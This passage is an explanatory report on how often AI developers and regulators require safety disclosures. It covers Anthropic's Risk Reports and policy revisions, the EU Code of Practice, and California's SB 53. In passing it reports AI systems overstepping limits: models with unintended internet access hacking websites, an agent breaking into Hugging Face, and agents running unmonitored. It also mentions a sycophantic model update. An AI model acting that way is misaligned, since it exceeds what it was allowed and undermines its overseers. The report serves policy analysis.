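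Developers can also sample real use. In its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI described a pilot that estimated how often the model would misbehave on conversations broadly representative of recent ChatGPT traffic, with identifying details removed. Such a sample stays up to date, and it gives a better estimate of how often problems occur than deliberately hard test cases do. But the score can change because people have started asking different questions, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations.

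A developer could test each round with a private, fixed core of prompts plus new ones of similar difficulty. If failures on the core fell from 5% to 1% while failures on the new prompts stayed at 5%, the model would probably have learned the test without becoming safer. An outside body could keep and run the core prompts so that the people training the model never saw them.

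## Reports on a calendar: Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whereas OpenAI never said when it would next update its hub. Each Risk Report assesses the dangers Anthropic's models pose as a group. The promise is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons or sabotage by a model. The schedule doesn't depend on model launches, so it is close to the one Greenblatt recommends.

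### From computing triggers to a calendar

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new evaluations after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after three months. Effective compute is the computing used to train a model, adjusted for more efficient methods. Tripling both the computing and the efficiency of the methods raises effective compute ninefold. Version 2, from October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit to six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training.

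Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses ninefold growth in a year as an example. If effective compute grows steadily by a factor of g each year, the number of months it takes to rise fourfold is

12 × ln 4 / ln g

At ninefold annual growth, the trigger would come after 7.6 months, so version 2's six-month limit would come first. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the trigger would come after 3.8 months. The old rule therefore made testing more frequent when progress sped up, which a fixed calendar does not do. But outsiders could not check whether Anthropic was following the compute trigger, because they did not know the company's effective compute, whereas they can check whether it meets a calendar deadline.

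Anthropic lengthened the time limit because of its experience in its first year under the policy. In its review of that year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and said the delay had improved them. It also concluded that the three-month rule had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods.

This is the nearest thing to direct evidence of how frequent deadlines affect AI safety work, and it supports the worry that they crowd out research. But it comes from a company explaining why it missed a deadline and then relaxed it. The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic ways of bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason before answering, though Anthropic did not blame haste for these omissions.

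The early rules set dates for testing, but companies still timed most of their publications to launches. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could automate AI research, so it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report on Opus 4.6 came out on 10 February 2026, five days after the launch.

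Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) strengthened the company's duty to report by introducing Risk Reports, but loosened its promises about safeguards. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

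### What the current rules require

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It combines a calendar with two event triggers.

| What makes a document due | What Anthropic must publish |
|---|---|
| Three to six months since the last Risk Report | A new Risk Report |
| The public launch of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks, at launch |
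| A judgement that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks, within 30 days |

A Risk Report's coverage date is no more than 30 days before publication. The report can mention later events, but Anthropic does not guarantee that it covers them fully. It must include every model in public use on the coverage date. It must also include any internal model that Anthropic has decided, by publication, could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than those in earlier Risk Reports. Any model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

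The 30-day limit for internal models runs from the day Anthropic makes its judgement, which may be long after staff start using the model. The comparison is well designed because it is with the last model Anthropic publicly analysed, so small increases add up. Suppose each new internal model poses 10% more risk than the one before, and Anthropic treats a 30% increase as significant. The third model would be 33% riskier than the last one publicly analysed, so it would trigger an analysis even though no single increase was significant.

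For each type of risk, the report must set out the evidence, the safeguards and the danger that remains, and then explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. It must also look back, in three ways:

1. It must describe noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in the previous report, including temporary ones.
2. It must review decisions to start using the internal models it covers, if Anthropic made them between reports, and say whether they still look reasonable.
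3. It must list changes to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's published safety goals, and any goals the company missed.

The first duty matters most for timeliness, because it should bring in short-lived faults that a snapshot on the coverage date would miss.

Anthropic can redact material for legal, commercial, privacy or safety reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full text, and they can object if the public version hides too much.

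### The two reports so far

Anthropic is known to have published two Risk Reports as of early December 2026. It had also published a pilot in 2025, which METR reviewed. The pilot relied mainly on evidence up to 20 August 2025.

| | February 2026 report | August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Late February, under the policy that took effect on the 24th | 14 August |
| Coverage date | No separate date | 15 July |
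| Models covered | All deployed Claude models, of which Opus 4.6 was the most capable | Models in public use on 15 July, and the internal Models 1 and 2 |
| Public launches since the previous report | First report | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 (with Mythos 5), Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 |
| Outside review | METR, on automated research only | None requested by Anthropic's trust |

Anthropic kept its promise on timing. The two reports came at most 171 days apart, and the six-month deadline was 24 August at the earliest. The next report is due by 14 February 2027.

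Anthropic published the August report 30 days after its coverage date, the longest gap allowed. Opus 5 launched on 24 July, within those 30 days, so the report did not have to cover it. If Anthropic publishes the next report on the last permitted day, Opus 5 will have been in use for 205 days before a Risk Report has to include it. Five more public launches followed between September and November. Each of these models had a system card, which gave the public some information, but a card describes one model and contains much less about the company.

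Between the two reports, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic released a separate risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-release model whose system card described a "striking leap" in its scores. Without that assessment, people would have waited until August for a full account of the risks from a model far ahead of any in the February report.

The August report disclosed faults in Anthropic's practices that launch documents might never have included, since they do not belong naturally in a card about any one model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards, during which contractors exchanged about 12 million messages a month with models that lacked bioweapon filters. The report also disclosed that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents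 with access to sensitive resources had once run without monitoring or restrictions.

The contractor gap also shows the limits of reporting on a calendar. Anthropic introduced filters of this kind in May 2025, so an eleven-month gap was probably still open when the first Risk Report came out in February. Halving the time between reports would have helped only if Anthropic had noticed the gap and chosen to disclose it.

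### Comparing one report with the next

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the most visible change between the reports, the rise in Anthropic's misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". A rating on a fixed scale is easy to follow over time, but it is coarse, and one wrong word can hide a change. In June, the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card gave the risk as "low", while the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. Anyone who compared the uncorrected summary with the August report would have thought nothing had changed.

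The argument behind the rating is a better basis for comparing reports than the rating itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. If Anthropic keeps the same claims in the next report, readers can see which have become weaker, even if the overall rating stays the same.

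Comparisons against Anthropic's thresholds are less reliable, because the company changed its definitions of two of them between the reports: automated AI research, and help with new biological and chemical weapons. A model that was below a threshold in both February and August may not have passed the same test both times. The August report helps by listing the changes to the policy. Anthropic could do more by judging its models against both the old and new definitions for one report, as a developer can run an old test alongside its replacement.

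### Models M and N

Suppose the developer of M and N follows Anthropic's policy and publishes a Risk Report on 30 January. It then publishes a new report either every three months or every six. Each report's coverage date is 30 days before its publication.

| Event | Reports every three months | Reports every six months |
|---|---|---|
| M retrained, 12 March | 30 April | 30 July |
| M given new tools, 15 May | 30 July | 30 July |
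| Faulty update to M, 3–7 June | Not covered | Not covered |

The dates in the first two rows apply only if the change affects a catastrophic risk. New tools might do so by making sabotage easier, but a change of tone probably would not, so the developer could leave it out. The June fault is missing because a model that endorses delusions, though it can do serious harm, does not fit any of the policy's main threats. If a weapons filter had failed for the same four days and the developer considered this noteworthy, it would have to report the failure on 30 July as a temporary change to its safeguards.

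For N, which staff begin to use on 1 May, everything depends on the developer's judgement:

- If it decides on 1 May that N could pose significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis by 31 May, 55 days before N's launch.
- If it reaches that decision on 15 June, the analysis is due by 15 July.
- If it never does, people may first learn about N from the system card on 25 July.

In the last case, the 30 July report doesn't have to cover N either, because N was not yet public on the coverage date of 30 June. N would first appear in a Risk Report on 30 October, or on the following 30 January if the developer reports every six months.

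### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model meets the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not properly judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

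A heavily redacted report on slightly weaker models therefore needs no review, and neither does a fully public report on a model that could replace the whole research staff. Exempting the public report makes some sense, since anyone can criticise a report they can read in full. Exempting the redacted report is harder to defend, because its readers cannot judge how close a model is to the threshold.

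Since 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's board, has also been able to demand a review of all or part of a report. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve them, and they must not have a financial interest in the company. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

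METR's review of the February report contains the kind of criticism a company is unlikely to publish about itself. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even though Anthropic had shared additional private material. METR was judging the quality of the argument, so its conclusion does not mean that the risk was high.

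METR (2026) published its review on 8 May, about ten weeks after the report, together with an updated version that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. By then Anthropic had released Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and the review did not apply to Mythos Preview. If reports come out every three months, a review that takes ten weeks appears just before the next report. The time needed for careful outside review is therefore a reason for longer gaps between full reports, as long as something else covers important changes in the meantime.

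The trust had not requested a review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks it should at least request one next time. The case for a review is strong, because the August report raised a risk rating, disclosed serious lapses and described an unreleased model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access like an employee's. They could notice changes between reports, which a reviewer who receives a finished document cannot. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part is the threshold for automated research, significant redactions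 in the next Risk Report will require an outside review.

### Who decides what is significant?

Both event triggers, and the rule on which internal models a report covers, depend on what Anthropic considers "significant". Model 2 could be judged a small or a large step, depending on the measure. According to Mowshowitz, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The researcher test seems more relevant to the risk of automated research.

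Anthropic included Model 2 even though it had no plans to release it, which is some evidence that it interprets the rule broadly. Outsiders would notice if a Risk Report were missing on 15 February 2027, but they cannot tell whether Anthropic left out another internal model. The SEC's study group found the same problem with Form 8-K.

Anthropic also has some discretion over timing. It can publish any time in a three-month window and choose a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so it can decide whether the report falls before or after a launch. The current window opened on 14 November, five days before the company's stock market listing. There is no sign that the listing affected the timing, but a fixed date would remove any doubt.

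Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem than deliberate omissions. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. He therefore doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice if its models were badly misaligned.

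### A policy that keeps changing

Anthropic revised the policy four times between the two Risk Reports.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes affecting Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated research and the use of staff feedback |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Changed the weapons threshold and the rules for analyses between reports |
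| 3.4 | 8 July | Changed the research threshold again, introduced the coverage date, required disclosure of redactions and let fewer staff see the full text |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter. The trust's new powers are an improvement, and so is the duty to disclose redactions, although Anthropic says its February report already met that standard. Other changes, such as the coverage date, made the policy easier to comply with. Anthropic introduced the coverage date only 37 days before the first report that used it. The company says it wanted its reports to be thorough and to stay useful for several months, which is hard if staff must keep adding last-minute news. This is a good reason to have a coverage date, though it does little to justify introducing one so close to a deadline.

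Under the changed research threshold in version 3.4, progress that continues at its old rate does not count as dramatic acceleration, even if AI tools double its speed while other factors, such as slower growth in computing, halve it. Anthropic's argument is that it sees no strong reason to expect progress to speed up in that case. This is reasonable, but the same threshold decides when outside review becomes compulsory, so a change in how Anthropic measures progress can also postpone a check on its reports.

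Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to change a threshold, or work around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls flexibility the policy's basic principle and says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on. One remedy would be to delay any change that weakens a reporting duty until after the next report, so that Anthropic could not relax a rule just before it applied.

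The Roadmap is even less binding. Anthropic calls its contents public goals and says they are "not hard commitments", though it promises to report when it fails to meet them. About once a year, Anthropic will also pay an outside reviewer to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that reports came out on time and had the required contents, but will not judge whether their conclusions are right.

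GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, takes a middle view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. It would rather Anthropic be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it will not follow. It also fears that other companies will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting Risk Reports.

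The first two reports mostly support the favourable part of that assessment. Anthropic published them on time and disclosed a good deal that embarrassed it. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, wrote in August that he had been wrong. But the most valuable parts, such as the disclosures about past practice, depend far more on the company's candour than on its schedule, and a competitor could publish on the same schedule and reveal very little.

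Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Scheduled reports may soon matter more, because a company that releases no models has no launches to prompt new system cards. Anthropic's next Risk Report is still due by 14 February.

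## Event triggers with a six-month limit: the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic sets the rules for its own Risk Reports, but a developer that signs the European Union's Code of Practice accepts rules it cannot change on its own and reports to a regulator that can fine it. Under the Code, the timing of reports depends more on events than on the calendar. A developer must report when it launches a model, changes one substantially or learns of a serious incident. If none of these happens, it must still report on its most capable models within six months.

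### What the Code is and who signed it

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These risks come from a model's unusually strong capabilities and could cause widespread harm in the EU. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how developers can meet this duty. The Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

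The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to these advanced models. Every signatory must assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks and consider the Code's examples, which include risks to public mental health.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and a signature is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Anthropic signed in 2025, and Meta announced in July of that year that it would not sign.

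The Act's duties for these developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The AI Office can block a model from the EU market, and refusing to answer its questions is an offence in itself (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For models already on sale when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

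### When reports are due

The main document is the Safety and Security Model Report. It resembles a system card, but the developer sends it to the AI Office and can redact only what national security law requires. In the report, the developer must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and give its test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must also describe the versions in use and provide the system prompt.

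| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Update after a deliberate change that seriously weakens the safety argument | Finished before users get the change |
| Update after any other event that does so | Within "a reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of it |
| Routine update for the developer's most capable models | Every six months, with three exemptions |
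| First report on a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved |

A company must send the AI Office each update to a Model Report within five business days of giving the update final approval. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver a Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version at once, explaining why the risks are acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape.

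The developer must still finish the tests before release, but the extension gives the team three more weeks for the report. The extra time answers part of Greenblatt's objection to launch deadlines.

Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests, many of them automated, at trigger points they choose and justify in advance. They could base these points on time, the computing used in training, or who has access to the model. For example, a developer might test every four weeks during training and again on the day staff begin to use the model. The results do not go straight into a report, but worrying ones must lead to a broader or full assessment.

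The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

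### Which events require an update

A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

- A condition has come about that the developer had named in advance as one that would defeat its argument.
- The model's abilities, its tendencies or the tools it can use have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computing for each answer.
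- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into different products.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better test methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment is materially wrong.

This list covers most of the ways a model can change after launch. Unlike Google DeepMind's and Amazon's triggers, it includes tendencies as well as abilities. The last example can require a new report even on a model that has not changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro might have needed one once researchers had a test for how well it could control its written reasoning.

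The trigger also covers incidents involving similar models, so an incident at one company can oblige another to act. After an OpenAI agent broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a competitor with a comparable agent may have had grounds to revisit its own report, but it would have needed to know how the break-in happened to do this properly.

For deliberate changes, the Code calls for the assessment before release. A later assessment would come too late to protect users from a change like the GPT-4o update. But the developer has to recognise in advance that the change matters. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it might have concluded that no new assessment was needed.

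### Four weeks of tests

The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for a full assessment, for most risks and test methods. The same standard applies to outside evaluators.

Four weeks of testing is a long time for a product that changes constantly. OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o came about every ten weeks, so four weeks of tests would have taken up 40% of the time between them. Anthropic's launches in 2026 came 25 days apart on average. At that pace, a developer that tested each model for four weeks would always have at least one model under test, and often two.

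Developers can shorten the work by reusing any part of an earlier assessment that still applies. A developer that adds a web browser to a chatbot may need new tests of cyberattacks and prompt injection but not of chemistry knowledge. Even so, if calling a change "material" would delay it by a month, the product team has a strong reason not to call it that. Quarterly reports do not create this incentive, because they come out whatever the team decides.

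### The six-month limit and its exemptions

The limit applies to a model that is among its developer's most capable models on the market. The developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months unless

1. the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report,
2. the developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or
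3. the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

An update between reports is due only after a *material* change, but the first exemption omits the word "material", so any change at all should bring the six-month limit back into force. The limit therefore covers small changes that didn't require an update when the developer made them.

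The second exemption spares a developer from describing a model it is about to replace, but the Code does not specify what happens if the new model arrives late or not at all. If a developer skipped a report and then cancelled the new model, as OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the AI Office would have neither the skipped report nor one on the new model.

The six-month limit matters little when launches come quickly. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 came out 84 and 69 days apart, so the AI Office should have received a report on each new top model long before another report on the old one was due. The limit matters more during a pause like Anthropic's. If Fable 5.2 is still among Anthropic's most capable public models next spring, and the company has changed it without sending an update, a new report will be due around 9 May 2027.

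The six-month limit does not apply to a model that is no longer among the most capable, even if hundreds of millions of people use it. Its developer has to report again only after a triggering event.

Every update must include a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the report has changed. This makes successive reports easier to compare, but the changelog covers changes to the report, so it may not list every change to the model.

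### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The third exemption has the widest effect, because it can apply to a model that has changed. The developer starts with a safe reference model, usually one that has passed a full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can also serve, even if nobody has assessed it to the Code's standard. The developer must know the reference model well, which the Code presumes for the developer's own models.

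Another model counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard small increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk.
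3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

A developer whose model passes for every risk does not have to update its report every six months, hire outside evaluators before launch, give outside researchers free access afterwards or publish a summary. It still has to send the AI Office a Model Report at launch that explains why the model passes.

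For comparisons between models, the European Commission's text generally treats each version as a separate model. A developer could therefore argue that the current version needs no six-monthly report because it is similarly safe to the version it launched. On that reading, a change that ended the first exemption would often qualify for the third. How many updates need no full report then depends on what the developer considers a small increase and how strictly the AI Office checks.

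The test is better suited to abilities than to behaviour. The GPT-4o update would probably have passed the benchmark condition, since a model does not need to know more to flatter people. The third condition covers differences in tendencies, but only those the developer knows about, and OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy.

A reference model can also turn out to be less safe than its developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or do all the work it had skipped. During that time, people may be using several models whose safety argument depends on a model that no longer qualifies as a reference.

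### Models M and N

The table shows how the Code would apply to M and N if their developer had signed it. The dates are based on business days in 2026, without adjusting for public holidays.

| Event | What the developer must do | When the AI Office hears |
|---|---|---|
| M launches, 10 January | Full assessment and Model Report | 10 January, or 30 January with the extension |
| M retrained, 12 March | Probably nothing, if only the tone changes | No date |
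| N in internal use, from 1 May | Lighter tests at its own trigger points | No date |
| M given new tools, 15 May | Full assessment and update before release, if the change is material | 22 May, or 12 June with the extension |
| Faulty update to M, 3–7 June | Incident report, if M seriously harmed someone | 17 June after a death, 22 June after other serious harm to health |
| N launches, 25 July | Full assessment and Model Report | 25 July, or 14 August with the extension |

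The decision in May about whether the new tools are material matters most. If the developer considers them material, the AI Office learns of them within a week, from an updated report due by 22 May. That report must describe the current version of M, so it should also reveal the March retraining, after 71 days. If the developer considers the tools immaterial, the next deadline is 10 July, six months after the first report. But N will launch 15 days later, so the second exemption lets the developer skip that report too, and the AI Office may never learn of the tools. Calling them immaterial would be hard to defend, though, because the Code lists new tools among its examples of material changes.

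The Code covers the June fault more clearly than Anthropic's policy does, because the Code counts serious harm to someone's mental health as a serious incident. The dates in the table assume that the developer learns of the harm on 7 June, when it withdraws the update. If it learns in August that a user was harmed in June, the 10 or 15 days start in August. If nobody was seriously harmed, the fault might still count as a near miss and require an update to the Model Report.

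N spends 85 days in internal use before its Model Report is due. The AI Office might already have a rough idea of N, because developers must outline in each Model Report how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how their more advanced models may differ. The developer must judge N's risks acceptable before staff use it, but does not have to send that judgement to anyone.

### Who decides that a change is material?

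The developer first decides whether a change requires an update. The AI Office can disagree only if it finds out about the change, and a missing update is as hard to notice as a missing Form 8-K.

The Code's best answer is to make the developer commit in advance. Each Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's argument for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer cannot easily deny that it has grounds for an update. A useful condition would be that more than 5% of attempts to get help with a weapon succeed, or that the model becomes able to run code without supervision. A condition such as "the risk increases substantially" would leave open what counts as substantial. The Code does not require figures, so the value of this rule depends on whether the AI Office rejects vague conditions.

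It also matters who in the company decides whether a change is material. Under the Code's model arrangement, the heads of research or product manage the risks from their own work, and a separate executive with no responsibility for that work monitors them. The person making the decision would then be different from the person whose launch it delays. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for dividing these roles and says that their division is the part of the Code's rules on responsibility that most needs clarification.

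### Small changes that add up

A developer could make ten changes, none of them material, and end up with a very different model. The Code addresses this mainly through safety margins. When a developer judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave room for later gains in ability, for tests that understate what the model can do, and for safeguards that fail.

Suppose that a score of 60 on a test of weapons knowledge marks an unacceptable level of risk. A model scores 48 at launch, and its developer sets aside 9 points for later improvement and 3 for errors in the test:

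48 + 9 + 3 = 60

The risk is only just acceptable. Each later update adds 2 points. After four updates, the margin still covers the total gain of 8 points. The fifth brings the gain to 10, and the argument in the Model Report no longer holds, even though each update was small.

This works because the trigger compares the model with the argument in the last report, not with the previous version. To notice a change, the developer still has to test small updates and compare the results with those at launch. The lighter tests could be used for this if the developer's trigger points include ordinary updates. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but leaves its size to the developer, and a developer that sets too small a margin will either have to report often or be tempted not to check for changes.

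Small increases that add up over several launches are harder to control. Suppose each new model scores 2 points higher than the last, which the developer treats as a small increase. If each model serves as the reference for the next, five launches could add 10 points without any outside evaluation. The Code does not clearly rule this out. Each model would have its own report, so an attentive official could spot the pattern, but requiring a comparison with the last model that went through outside evaluation would be simpler. Anthropic's policy has a similar rule.

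### What the public gets

Most of this information never reaches the public. Signatories publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code sets no deadline for these summaries. The public still depends mainly on system cards, and developers decide when to publish those and what to include.

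In a confidential report, a developer can describe an unfixed weakness without helping attackers, and has less reason to fear that customers will misread a bad result. But such reports give customers and researchers nothing to act on, so the regulator has to do all the checking.

The AI Office may not have enough people to read the updates it receives. The EU announced a new enforcement team of 38 in July 2026, according to McNeil (2026), and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A Model Report with every relevant test result is long, and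 getting updates within five days helps the office little if its staff cannot read them.

The Code also requires developers to offer a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after launch, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. These evaluators could notice a change that the developer had considered immaterial. However, the developer does not have to give them access if the model has passed the "similarly safe" test.

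### How signatories have complied

The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many updates developers have filed or skipped. The public evidence is indirect and not very encouraging.

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for outside testing. Most of the testing times that developers have disclosed, such as the three working days for Claude Opus 4.6, are much shorter, even for models launched after the Act's duties began to apply. This does not prove a breach, since the 20 days are only an example and other testers may have had longer. OpenAI has promised to check its reports every six months, which is weaker than the Code's duty to send an updated report unless an exemption applies.

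The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. It adds that many developers had published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none, although the Act requires one. If developers neglect a simple public duty, their confidential reports may also need close checking.

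The incidents of summer 2026 were the first real test of the event triggers. OpenAI's agent had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notification reached officials but not lawmakers, or arrived after the post. The AI Office later decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

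The Commission had opened no formal case by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its test environment. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company never releases may fall under the Act. The answer would determine whether the AI Office can enforce anything against a model like N during its 85 days of internal use. The Code's signatories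 have promised to assess risks throughout development, but the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act.

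## Quarterly summaries and incident deadlines: the laws of California and New York

It is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that only its developer's staff use. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, explicitly covers such models and requires the largest developers to report on them to the state, normally every three months. New York has passed a very similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

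### Who must report, and when

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training. The law's strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The full text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets several deadlines.

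| What starts the clock | What a large developer must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Publish a transparency report by the release date | The public |
| Three months, or "another reasonable schedule" | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Discovery of a critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services |
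| Discovery that an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury | Disclose it within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |
| One year | Review the company's safety framework and update it if necessary | The public, if the framework changes |
| A material change to the framework | Publish the new version and the reason within 30 days | The public |

The transparency report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets this requirement.

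A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

### Why one law needs several clocks

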